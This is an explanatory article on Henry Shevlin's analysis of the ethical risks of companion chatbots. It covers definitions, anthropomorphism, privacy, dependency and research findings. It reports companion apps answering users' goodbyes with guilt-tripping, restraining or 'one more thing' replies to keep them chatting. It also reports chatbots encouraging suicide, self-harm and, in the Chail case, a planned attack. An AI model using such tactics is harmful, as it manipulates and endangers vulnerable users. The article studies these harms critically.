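# Henry Shevlin on the ethical risks of Social AI and companion chatbots

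## What is Social AI, and what does Shevlin's paper set out to do?

Social AI refers to chatbots whose main purpose is to provide company, whether as a friend, a romantic partner or just something to talk to. The best-known Western example is Replika, an app that gives each user a personal "AI companion" and keeps track of their conversations. In *All too human?* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin surveyed the ethical risks of these products and suggested how developers might reduce them. The paper is article 0003 in the second 2024 issue of *Law, Ethics and Technology*, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*.

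The paper has four parts. Shevlin begins with a short history of conversational AI and sorts existing products into types. The second part is about anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states to a non-human system, usually with the implication that this is a mistake. In the third part, Shevlin groups harms into four categories: well-being; dependency and the loss of social skills; influence and manipulation; and privacy and data ownership. The last part is about design, and Shevlin leaves regulation for future work.

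Despite cataloguing the risks, Shevlin explicitly denies that Social AI will "inevitably be a net negative", and names relief from loneliness and help in working through past traumas among its possible benefits. Shevlin thinks the outcome will depend on how responsibly people develop, regulate and use the technology. The paper argues only that the potential harms are serious enough that ethicists and developers should identify them and start to reduce them. In the conclusion, Shevlin grants that many readers will find AI companions disturbing or even dystopian. Shevlin calls that reaction legitimate, but thinks the growing popularity of the products is a reason for ethicists to engage with them.

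Shevlin has worked at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence since 2017 and is now its associate director for education. According to Shevlin's CV, since May 2026 Shevlin has also been a philosopher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where the job includes work on human-AI relationships. Google sells a chatbot, Gemini, so Shevlin now works for a company with a stake in the subject. The Leverhulme Trust funded the paper, which predates the DeepMind post by two years, though Google had given Shevlin $50,000 in 2022 for work on language models and empathy. Cambridge University Press is due to publish Shevlin's short book, *Ethics of Social AI*, in December 2026.

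Another 2024 paper has nearly the same title as Shevlin's. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), who wrote it at Google DeepMind before Shevlin worked there, discuss the risks of human-like design in all conversational AI. They start from design features (a name, a realistic voice, a "typing" icon, emojis) and trace them from social robots through voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa to today's chatbots. They note that some human-like features are an accident of training, because models learn to imitate text full of people describing their own states and experiences. Shevlin starts from a kind of product and its purpose, so general assistants like ChatGPT, which are central to the DeepMind paper, are peripheral to his.

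### From ELIZA to Replika

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a person typed and turning the words back as questions. It was extremely simple by present standards, but many of the students who tried it found it easy to talk to and told it personal things. Progress over the next decades was slow, and much of the interest was theoretical. The Loebner Prize, a contest launched in 1990, had judges try to tell programs from people in typed conversation. By the time it ended in 2019, it had produced little that people would want as a companion.

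Shevlin's *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships* (2024), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Generative AI*, traces the development of large language models to two inventions. Word2Vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, represents words as lists of numbers that capture relations of meaning and grammar. The transformer, from 2017, lets a model relate words to one another across longer stretches of text. Transformers also handle many computations in parallel, so developers could get much better results simply by making the models bigger. OpenAI's GPT series is the most familiar example of these large language models.

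Companion chatbots were on the market years before ChatGPT. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an "empathetic" conversation partner, and 660 million people have reportedly talked to it. Replika followed in 2017 and had more than 10 million registered users by 2023. Both figures count everyone who ever signed up or tried the product, so they are a poor guide to how many people keep using a companion chatbot. Large language models later made chatbots more fluent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It reached 100 million users within two months, and many new friendship and romance apps followed.

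### The definition and the two classifications

Shevlin defines Social AI as conversational AI whose "primary purpose is meeting social needs such as companionship and romance", and adds that such systems can typically sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. A chatbot built for tutoring, therapy or medical advice is not Social AI by this definition, even if it is just as pleasant to talk to, because its primary purpose is different.

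It is less clear what determines a system's purpose. In the paper, Shevlin also writes of systems "optimised" for social needs, which is a matter of engineering, but the handbook chapter has "developed and marketed", which is partly a matter of advertising. The difference doesn't matter for Replika, though it would for a general assistant that a company tuned to be warm and attentive but sold as an office tool.

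Shevlin classifies Social AI systems in two ways, by the character they present and by how people develop and use them. These distinctions are useful because different types carry different risks and may need different remedies.

| Sorted by | Type | What marks it out | Shevlin's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Open Persona | Users choose the personality and appearance | Replika, anima.ai, candy.ai |
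| Persona | Defined Persona | The personality or appearance comes ready-made | Xiaoice, Digi, character.ai (fictional characters) |
| Persona | Real Persona | The system imitates an actual person, living or dead | caryn.ai, typical.me, character.ai (celebrities) |
| Origin | Commercial | A company develops and markets it | Replika, Xiaoice, Digi |
| Origin | Community-Driven | Hobbyists build it, often on open models | chub.ai, tavernAI, Project Replikant |
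| Origin | Indirect | People use a system for company that its makers intended for another purpose | ChatGPT, Woebot (as potential cases) |

Replika is an Open Persona system because users choose their companion's appearance and, to a large extent, its personality. It is also Commercial because a company develops it and sells it as a friend or partner. Its users have the most to lose, and there is a known firm to hold responsible. If a hobbyist instead trained one of Meta's open LLaMA models to talk like a particular actress, the result would be Real Persona and Community-Driven. The actress would have a stake in it even though she had never used it, and users would get a system with less scrutiny and fewer safeguards. Shevlin notes that some community projects have involved illegal content.

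The persona types are less distinct than they look in the table. In the body of the paper, Shevlin groups candy.ai with services that offer predefined personalities, which would make it a Defined Persona system, but the table lists it as an example of Open Persona. A service where people pick a ready-made character and then adjust it would fit both descriptions. Character.ai appears under two headings because it hosts both fictional characters and imitations of celebrities. In the handbook chapter, Shevlin uses a simpler division between Real Persona and Fictional Persona systems. This loses little, because the amount of choice users have is a matter of degree, while whether a chatbot imitates an actual person usually has a definite answer and also matters to the person imitated.

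### Where ChatGPT fits

Shevlin's definition of Social AI excludes ChatGPT, for two reasons. OpenAI neither developed nor marketed it as a companion. It was also badly suited to a lasting relationship, because its limited context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at one time) meant it would lose track of earlier conversations. Shevlin acknowledges that people used it for entertainment and even romance anyway.

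The second reason soon became outdated. By the time of the handbook chapter, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, and Shevlin notes there that ChatGPT can now carry information from one conversation to another and follow a user's standing instructions, such as a request to stop using emojis. OpenAI meant these features mainly to make ChatGPT a better writing tool, but they also give the user and the system a lasting shared context and, in Shevlin's view, even shared norms.

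That leaves purpose, which was the main criterion from the start. Under Shevlin's definition, Social AI systems only "typically" sustain relationships, so ChatGPT's memory, whether poor or good, does not settle whether it counts as one. But a definition based on purpose can exclude the product that a lonely person actually turns to. Shevlin's Indirect category partly addresses this problem. People may come to rely on AI therapists, life coaches and tutors for company, and rules written for Social AI in the narrow sense might not cover those systems, so Shevlin wants them included when people consider the risks.

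The answer is partial because Indirect Social AI is a class of uses, whereas the Commercial and Community-Driven types are classes of products. ChatGPT fails the definition of Social AI but appears in the table as a potential kind of it. Shevlin has a neater solution in the handbook chapter. For versatile platforms such as ChatGPT and Character.ai, he suggests classifying the individual relationship, or even the individual use, since the same person might want help with code on one occasion and idle chat on another. He distinguishes five broad kinds of relationship: professional, therapeutic, caring, friendly and romantic. Only the friendly and romantic kinds clearly count as Social AI, and he warns that the boundaries blur easily.

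To classify relationships one needs some idea of when there is a relationship at all. Shevlin proposes four features which, when all are present, make it useful to think of someone's dealings with an AI system in that way:

- They are persistent: they go on over time and across many meetings, unlike a single encounter.
- They are dynamic, in that they grow and change in character as friendships and love affairs do.
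- They are personalised. People do not treat all their friends alike, and a coding assistant that responds to every user in the same way may fail here.
- They are anthropomorphic, which in this chapter means that the user attributes attitudes, emotions or goals to the system, whether sincerely or in a spirit of play.

Shevlin does not offer this list as a strict definition and places no moral weight on whether something counts as a relationship. Still, the list can distinguish between users of the same product, which the definition of Social AI cannot. Memory and custom instructions largely provide the first three features, but the fourth depends on the user, so two people could spend the same hours with the same assistant and only one of them have a relationship with it. Someone who tries Replika for an evening and deletes it has used Social AI without forming a relationship, while someone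 who has confided in ChatGPT every night for a year may well have formed one with a product outside the definition. The four features are probably the better guide to who is exposed to a risk such as dependency, which takes time and attachment to develop. The definition by purpose is more useful for working out what responsibilities a company takes on when it sells a product as a friend.

### How many people use AI for company

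The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and 82% had used it to look up information. The social media company Pinterest also appears to have been involved, judging by the title of Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*.

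Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar figure in a survey two months earlier. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults it questioned in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, and most of those who did said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). In the United States, nearly two in three teenagers and "tweens" use chatbots of some kind. Most children in that research said they used them for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

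These figures don't count the customers of Replika or its competitors. Gallup's 33% covers one use of AI among several, and it presumably includes many people who get their company from a general assistant, which Shevlin calls Indirect use. It may also include anything from an evening's curiosity to a daily attachment. Respondents' ratings suggest that much of this companionship is fairly lukewarm, since in most countries they were more likely to rate it medium in quality than high or low. But the ratings varied widely between countries. Gault reported that almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles. About 93% of all the young people in the survey had at least one strong in-person friendship.

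## How can Social AI deceive, influence or expose people?

Surveys of how many people use AI for company may not show what those people think they are talking to. Shevlin distinguishes between ironic and unironic anthropomorphism. In ironic anthropomorphism, people treat a chatbot as though it had feelings but don't believe on reflection that it does, much as children do with a stuffed toy. Unironic anthropomorphism is sincere and literal, as when a caller mistakes an automated telephone service for a human operator.

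Shevlin thinks that some of the risks of Social AI are smaller if users are only playing. A user who is convinced that Replika returns their love is more likely to put it ahead of human friends than one who sees it as a kind of video game, but a data leak would hurt both equally. Many people probably fall between the two. In *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, Shevlin quotes a Replika user who knew that the companion was an AI but added that "it doesn't matter. He is real to me."

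### How many users are sincere?

Shevlin thinks many users' reports are best read as sincere, though he calls it premature to say that users consistently believe their companions have minds. Part of his evidence comes from early 2023, when Replika suspended erotic roleplay and many users were devastated. One complained that the company had taken away their best friend. Another compared the change to a lobotomy and wrote that "the person I knew is gone". A third said the relationship was as real as their marriage.

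The distress was clearly real, but it is weak evidence of what these users believed. People grieve when a television series kills off a favourite character. Someone who says they miss "the person I knew" may mean it literally, or may miss a familiar voice and a nightly routine. The quotations also come from press reports, and journalists have reason to quote the most upset users.

Blake Lemoine is a better case because he acted on his belief and suffered for it. Part of his job at Google, as Madeline Reinecke describes it on an Oxford ethics blog, was to chat with a language model called LaMDA and look for discriminatory speech. In June 2022 he announced that LaMDA was sentient. He thought it deserved some form of legal representation, and Google eventually dismissed him. People don't usually lose their jobs over something they are only pretending to believe, so Shevlin is surely right that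 Lemoine was sincere. But he is only one person, and he became famous because his reaction was so unusual. The case does show that technical knowledge doesn't reliably prevent the belief, since Lemoine knew far more about language models than most Replika users do.

The third piece of evidence is a survey by Colombatto and Fleming. They first explained to respondents that people are "experiencers" with an inner life, whereas thermostats and bread machines are not. Shevlin's *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status* (2024) describes the scale respondents used to rate ChatGPT, which ran from 1 ("clearly not an experiencer") through 50 ("somewhat") to 100 ("clearly an experiencer"). A third of respondents chose 1, and the other two-thirds gave ChatGPT at least some degree of consciousness. People more familiar with ChatGPT tended to give it higher scores.

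That two-thirds includes anyone who answered 5 or 10. Such a low score might mean only that the respondent wasn't prepared to rule consciousness out, a position many philosophers share. The link with familiarity is also hard to interpret, because people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may use it more. Shevlin allows that the result could be an outlier or reflect the novelty of the technology. But he points out that OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to form relationships, so he expects products designed for that purpose to elicit stronger attributions of consciousness.

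Reinecke argues that seeing a mind in a chatbot is bound to be common because of basic facts about human psychology. The evidence so far shows that people do this, but not how often. Shevlin's estimate in the later paper, "some unknown but non-trivial proportion" of users, seems about right.

### Are companions deceptive by design?

Companion apps encourage users to treat software as a friend. If the software has no feelings, the product may seem to deceive everyone who uses it. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025), an article in *AI and Society*, offers some support for this view. It argues that developers purposely design social AI to evoke moral responses, by giving it traits and ways of interacting that people consider morally important in one another.

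Shevlin calls the view that Social AI is always deceptive "radical" and thinks it may be too hasty. People routinely choose to treat things as if they had minds, without anyone deceiving them. He adds that future systems might really have some of the mental states that users attribute to them. He also quotes Amanda Sharkey's remark that "[s]ome deceptions can be harmless fun", but a harmless deception is still a deception, so this supports a slightly different point.

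The main problem with this reply is that it covers only users who are engaged in make-believe, and Shevlin has just argued that many users are not. If a sincere user believes a companion's declarations of love, the product has given them a false belief, and the company may well profit from it. Shevlin seems to acknowledge this when he suggests that developers should regularly remind users that the system has no mind, because the reminders are meant to keep users aware that they are pretending.

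People who know they are only pretending that a chatbot has a mind may still become attached to it. *The Illusion of Sentience*, a blog post on the limits of human-like AI, compares the impression of a mind to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. It draws on the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's idea of "imaginative perception", a blend of seeing and imagining through which people experience an object as if it were alive. On this account, users can know that a chatbot feels nothing and still have feelings for it. Although these users have not been deceived, they may find it just as hard to leave the chatbot as users who have.

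All of this assumes that users who believe their companions have minds are mistaken. Shevlin adopts this as a working assumption and considers it highly unlikely that existing chatbots have conscious states. But he calls the foundation for such claims "rather a fragile one", because there is no agreed science of consciousness. In *Consciousness, Machines, and Moral Status*, he explains that researchers keep proposing theories of consciousness but rarely refute any.

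Even a single theory can give conflicting answers. Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with the sharing of information across a whole system. On a loose reading, quite simple machines might qualify, but a stricter reading also requires capacities such as working memory, and far fewer systems would qualify. Asking the chatbot doesn't help either, because companies have probably trained their models not to claim consciousness, and a model without that training would have learned to talk about inner experience from the human writing in its data. Few experts thought that LaMDA was a serious candidate for sentience, but they had no agreed reason for ruling it out.

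This uncertainty probably matters less to the deception argument than it first appears. Even if a chatbot were conscious, a user could be wrong to believe that it loved them, because it could conceivably have experiences without loving the user.

### Anthropomimesis and the designer's responsibility

The term anthropomorphism directs attention to the user, who attributes human qualities to a system and may be mistaken. Shevlin has since developed the concept of anthropomimesis, which means building human-like features into a system and is the subject of *The Anthropomimetic Turn in Contemporary AI* (Shevlin, 2026). Axelsson and Shevlin apply the distinction to robots in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) and use it to assign responsibility. Someone who becomes convinced that a plain vacuum cleaner is fond of them is largely responsible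 for that belief, but a company that gives a product a voice, a personality and a habit of professing affection is responsible for the predictable effects.

Axelsson and Shevlin make an exception for vulnerable users. Developers may be responsible for the reactions of children or people with cognitive impairments even when a system has few human-like features. They also acknowledge that designers may introduce such features without meaning to. This matters for chatbots because some of their human-like language is a by-product of training on human text, as Akbulut and colleagues noted.

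The distinction is hard to apply, and Axelsson and Shevlin acknowledge that existing measures do not clearly separate a robot's features from people's perceptions of it. One database, for example, uses features such as eyelashes and a nose to predict how humanlike people will find a robot. In a dispute over a companion app, it would be difficult to show how much of a user's belief came from the design rather than from the user. Still, the concept makes it possible to criticise a design without first finding out what its users believe.

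Companies have a commercial reason to make their chatbots seem human. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, point out that human-like design can help a company engage and retain users while users and institutions bear the harm. Most of the 22 studies they reviewed focused on risks, but few connected measured effects to concrete guidance for designers.

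### From affection to influence

People listen to their friends, and Shevlin worries that Social AI could exploit this, as word-of-mouth advertising and multi-level marketing do. Users who ask a companion they regard as a friend or lover what to buy may give its answer a lot of weight, and may not realise that a commercial motive has shaped it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceit. By that standard, a recommendation with a concealed sponsor is at least partly manipulation, even if the product is good.

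The best direct evidence of manipulation by companion apps concerns a simpler commercial goal, keeping the user from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the 1,200 replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

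De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics worked. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | Wording (shortened) | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
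|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

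The researchers describe the largest effect as a fourteenfold increase in engagement. That figure applies only to the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral goodbye. The extra time people stayed rose about sixfold, to a little over a minute and a half. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and enjoyment had no measurable effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants answered a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it.

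In a further experiment with 1,137 people, the needy and coercive replies made participants more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The most effective tactic, the promise of "one more thing", had neither effect, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies that respond to customer complaints might therefore drop the needy and coercive replies but keep promising "one more thing".

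The study doesn't show that companies wrote these lines deliberately. Several of the apps host user-created characters, and a language model could easily have picked up clinginess from fiction. But Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't need such replies. The results also complicate Shevlin's account, because the tactic didn't require affection. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, apparently by exploiting curiosity and good manners. De Freitas and colleagues think guilt might work better on people in long, intimate relationships with a chatbot, but they didn't test any such people.

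### Opinions and politics

Companions may also influence their users' ethical and political views, even if nobody intends it. Shevlin thinks developers could stop a chatbot from recommending a candidate or a religion, but he doubts they could make it neutral about everything, since values also come into conversations about shopping, music and books. Users would probably soon tire of a companion with no values of its own, but the opinions that make a chatbot good company also let it influence people.

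*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments spanning 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than people including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Their advantage came mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers restricted an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Persuading people this way is quite different from the personal influence that Shevlin describes.

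Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation.

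The experiment used a custom-built chatbot rather than a companion app, so it is weak evidence of what a trusted friend could do. Replika can start conversations, and lonely users may be happy to discuss whatever it brings up. Shevlin's main example also doesn't fit neatly into either condition, because a user who asks a companion for advice is having an open conversation in which only the motive behind the advice is hidden. Such advice could be as effective as open persuasion and as hard to detect as covert persuasion, but none of these experiments tested it.

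There is little sign so far of large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about politics, but influence over what users buy or confide would be harder for outsiders to detect.

People who don't believe a chatbot has a mind may be more open to its influence than people who do. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people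 had described AI as unable to hold a genuine opinion or as having a fixed one, so there seemed little point in arguing with it. The participants were talking to strangers about low-stakes topics, but the results suggest that ironic anthropomorphism protects people less from bad advice than from false beliefs about love.

### Privacy

People tell companion chatbots things that they would not tell a search engine. Kara, writing for a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, cites a warning by Boch and Thomas that one-sided bonds with systems that simulate empathy can encourage people to disclose sensitive information. The young people in Young Life's survey who confided in their AI companions seem to be an example of this. The sensitive information people disclose may include sexual preferences, marital problems or thoughts of suicide.

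When Shevlin wrote the 2024 paper, Replika had not had a significant data breach, and the company said it protected conversations with firewalls, passwords and limits on staff access. Other chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, had already leaked users' prompts.

Good security doesn't settle whether a company should be collecting the data at all. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for problems that did not involve a leak. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, which included intimate conversations, and had lacked an effective way to keep children off the service.

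### Copies of real people

Real Persona systems can also harm people who have never used them. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* published what it presented as the first interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher since his severe brain injury in 2013. The answers came from an AI imitation of Schumacher, reportedly hosted on Character.ai, and the magazine's editor lost her job. Character.ai did not require consent from the people its chatbots imitated.

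Some celebrities sell access to chatbot copies of themselves. The influencer Caryn Marjorie created one with the start-up Forever Voices. It cost $1 a minute and reportedly earned more than $72,000 in its first week, which would amount to about 1,200 hours of conversation. Anyone who made an unauthorised copy could take some of that business, and Shevlin notes that further protections may be needed, though he doesn't propose a particular law. In the handbook chapter, he describes the legal position as murky. California restricts the unauthorised use of a person's name, voice or likeness, and Meta has paid celebrities to license their identities. It is less clear what should happen when a voice is merely similar to someone's. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, for example, its voice reminded many users of Scarlett Johansson.

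Shevlin's more speculative worry is that a good enough copy of a person could reveal what that person would prefer to keep private. He bases this on the "Digital Dan" project, which used GPT-3 to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with Dennett's consent. The researchers put ten questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. They then asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer from the five. The experts were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted.

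Shevlin takes this to suggest that a carefully trained model would answer much as the person it imitates would, whether or not that person wanted to answer. He imagines people asking a copy of a politician hard questions and judging the politician by its replies. The experiment doesn't quite support this. It shows that the model could write answers that experts mistook for Dennett's, which is possible even if Dennett would have disagreed with them. Dennett had also published his views at length, so imitating them is much easier than working out what a politician privately thinks.

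However, even an inaccurate copy could harm the person it imitates. Readers of *Die Aktuelle* learned nothing about Schumacher's real thoughts, but the interview was still distressing. If people come to trust such copies, politicians might have to answer for opinions they have never held.

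## Do companion chatbots help or harm the people who use them?

When Shevlin wrote the 2024 paper, most evidence on the effects of companion chatbots came from existing users who had agreed to talk about them, and who were mostly pleased. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular Replika users recruited through Reddit. (Shevlin gives the number as 70, perhaps from an earlier version of the paper.) The users rated Replika's effect on parts of their lives from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The average was 5.2 for social interactions and 4.8 for relationships with family and friends, although the most common answer to both questions was a neutral 4. The researchers also asked 135 people who did not use Replika to imagine using it, and they expected it to be harmful.

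Most of the Replika users whom Skjuve and colleagues interviewed for a 2021 study thought the app had improved their well-being, though some had lost interest in meeting other people. A qualitative study of people who used chatbots while grieving also had broadly positive findings. Some participants simulated conversations with someone who had died, and one found that a chatbot resembling their father helped in a way that friends and family couldn't.

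Other researchers found more to worry about. Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed posts about mental health on a Replika forum. They found many cases of the chatbot encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They also found users who had become emotionally dependent on it. Xie and Pentina (2022) interviewed 14 Replika users. Four felt deeply attached or even addicted to the chatbot, and another five admitted to some connection with it. One said the time he spent with his chatbot had harmed his real life.

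These findings are compatible because the researchers studied different people. Someone whom Replika made miserable has probably deleted it, so a survey of regular users will miss them, while forum posts about mental health will overrepresent problems. In *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, Shevlin concludes that "many if not most users" seem to benefit. But he points out that the participants were self-selected and that the studies relied on self-reports, usually collected only once.

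### The Belgian death and the Chail case

In 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on a model from Chai Research. According to press reports Shevlin cites, the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and his widow was convinced he would still be alive without it.

The conversations are good evidence that the product failed badly with a suicidal user. They can't show whether he would have lived if he had never used it, since his despair may have led him to the chatbot. Shevlin introduces the case as a consequence of Replika suspending erotic roleplay, which drove some users to platforms with fewer safeguards. But he gives no evidence that this man was one of them.

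The other case is Jaswant Singh Chail's. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. (Shevlin's 2024 paper places the arrest at Buckingham Palace, which the handbook chapter corrects.) Chail had a Replika girlfriend called Sarai and believed he would be reunited with her after death. He received a nine-year sentence in October 2023.

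Shevlin writes that Chail's conversations with Sarai "heavily exacerbated" his behaviour. Mr Justice Hilliard, whose sentencing remarks Shevlin quotes, was more cautious. He said that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement that an expert, Dr Brown, "thought he appeared to have been given" by the chatbot. That leaves open whether Chail would have gone to Windsor anyway. Guingrich and Graziano note that he had wanted to kill the Queen before his relationship with the chatbot. The chatbot therefore didn't give him the idea, though it may well have made him more determined.

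### Dependency and loneliness

Someone can use a chatbot every day, and be very fond of it, without depending on it in a harmful way. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that reliance becomes excessive when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They looked for signs of this in 114 conversations donated by 110 Replika and Character.AI users, excluding roleplay-only conversations. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations, but evidence of harm in only 10.5%, or about 12. Harm may be more common, because a transcript won't usually show that a user has stopped seeing friends.

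People who depend on a companion chatbot also depend on the company that runs it. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, using Reddit posts, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found changes to the platform, such as new safety restrictions or the withdrawal of a model, more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public.

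It is hard to tell whether companion chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people seek them out. Users in Laestadius and colleagues' study generally said they had been lonely before they tried Replika. Companion users could therefore be lonelier than other people even if the app did them some good. One user in the study needed Replika because they were about to harm themselves and had no "real people" to talk to. Shevlin treats this as a sign of dependency, but also as a reminder that some users have no better option.

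Researchers can partly address this problem by following the same people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, tended to keep doing so. The heavier users at the second survey had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between heavier use and lower well-being.

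This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't settle what caused what. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so some users may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The associations were also weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't take the second survey. The most intensive users were especially likely to drop out.

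### Three routes to social deskilling

A companion chatbot might make someone happy and still leave them worse at dealing with people. The term "deskilling" comes from the political economist Harry Braverman, who used it in 1974 for the way employers break complex work into simple tasks to weaken workers' power. It now covers any case where a technology causes people to lose a skill or never acquire it. *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships* describes three ways Social AI might do something like this.

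One risk is that chatbots provide poor practice for dealing with people. Someone who has only played chess against a basic computer program may be unprepared for a serious opponent. Similarly, people who learn to socialise with a chatbot that rarely disagrees and has no priorities of its own may struggle when other people disagree with them or have different priorities. This is presumably a bigger danger for teenagers than for adults who learned social skills long ago.

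Users of romantic apps can design a girlfriend who will rarely refuse them anything, and Shevlin worries that they will come to expect the same of human partners. He cites Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2023), who studied Replika users' comments on Reddit and found that users training a "girlfriend bot" tended to repeat old ideas about male mastery over women and technology.

The third route involves lost support more than lost skill. Friends help each other move house, take up hobbies together and sometimes start families. A chatbot can talk about all of this but do very little of it, so someone who relies on one instead of making friends may have nobody to ask for practical help.

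*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) gives some support to the worry about expectations. It reports that young adults in relationships with AI companions held human partners to excessively high standards, and some judged potential partners against the companion. But participants also thought the relationship had made them better at communicating and more confident about dating, which is the opposite of what the chess analogy would lead us to expect. People aren't always good judges of their own social skills, however, so it would be useful to hear from the participants' later partners.

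Shevlin also considers a moral version of the problem. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people, and users who are rude or cruel to a chatbot might form similar habits. The evidence is thin, and one study found no significant relationship between people's politeness to assistants such as Siri and Alexa and their politeness to other adults. Shevlin doesn't find this very reassuring, because people are much more attached to companion chatbots than to Siri.

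Guingrich and Graziano cite some anecdotal evidence on the other side, from a parent in a 2021 study whose son would shout when ignored, apparently because Google's voice assistant responded to that tone. They add that if people do pick up habits from chatbots, a polite and warm companion might make them kinder.

### What the randomised trials found

Shevlin wanted studies that followed people over time, perhaps by randomly assigning them to use Social AI or to a control condition. Random assignment keeps the results from being skewed by lonely people seeking companions out. Three larger trials have since appeared, though only one fits his description closely. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had people talk to ChatGPT every day. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal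 Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared Replika with word games. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away from people who already used it.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Groups | Loneliness | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Text or one of two voice modes, with one of three kinds of topic | Fell very slightly overall | Contact with people fell very slightly overall |
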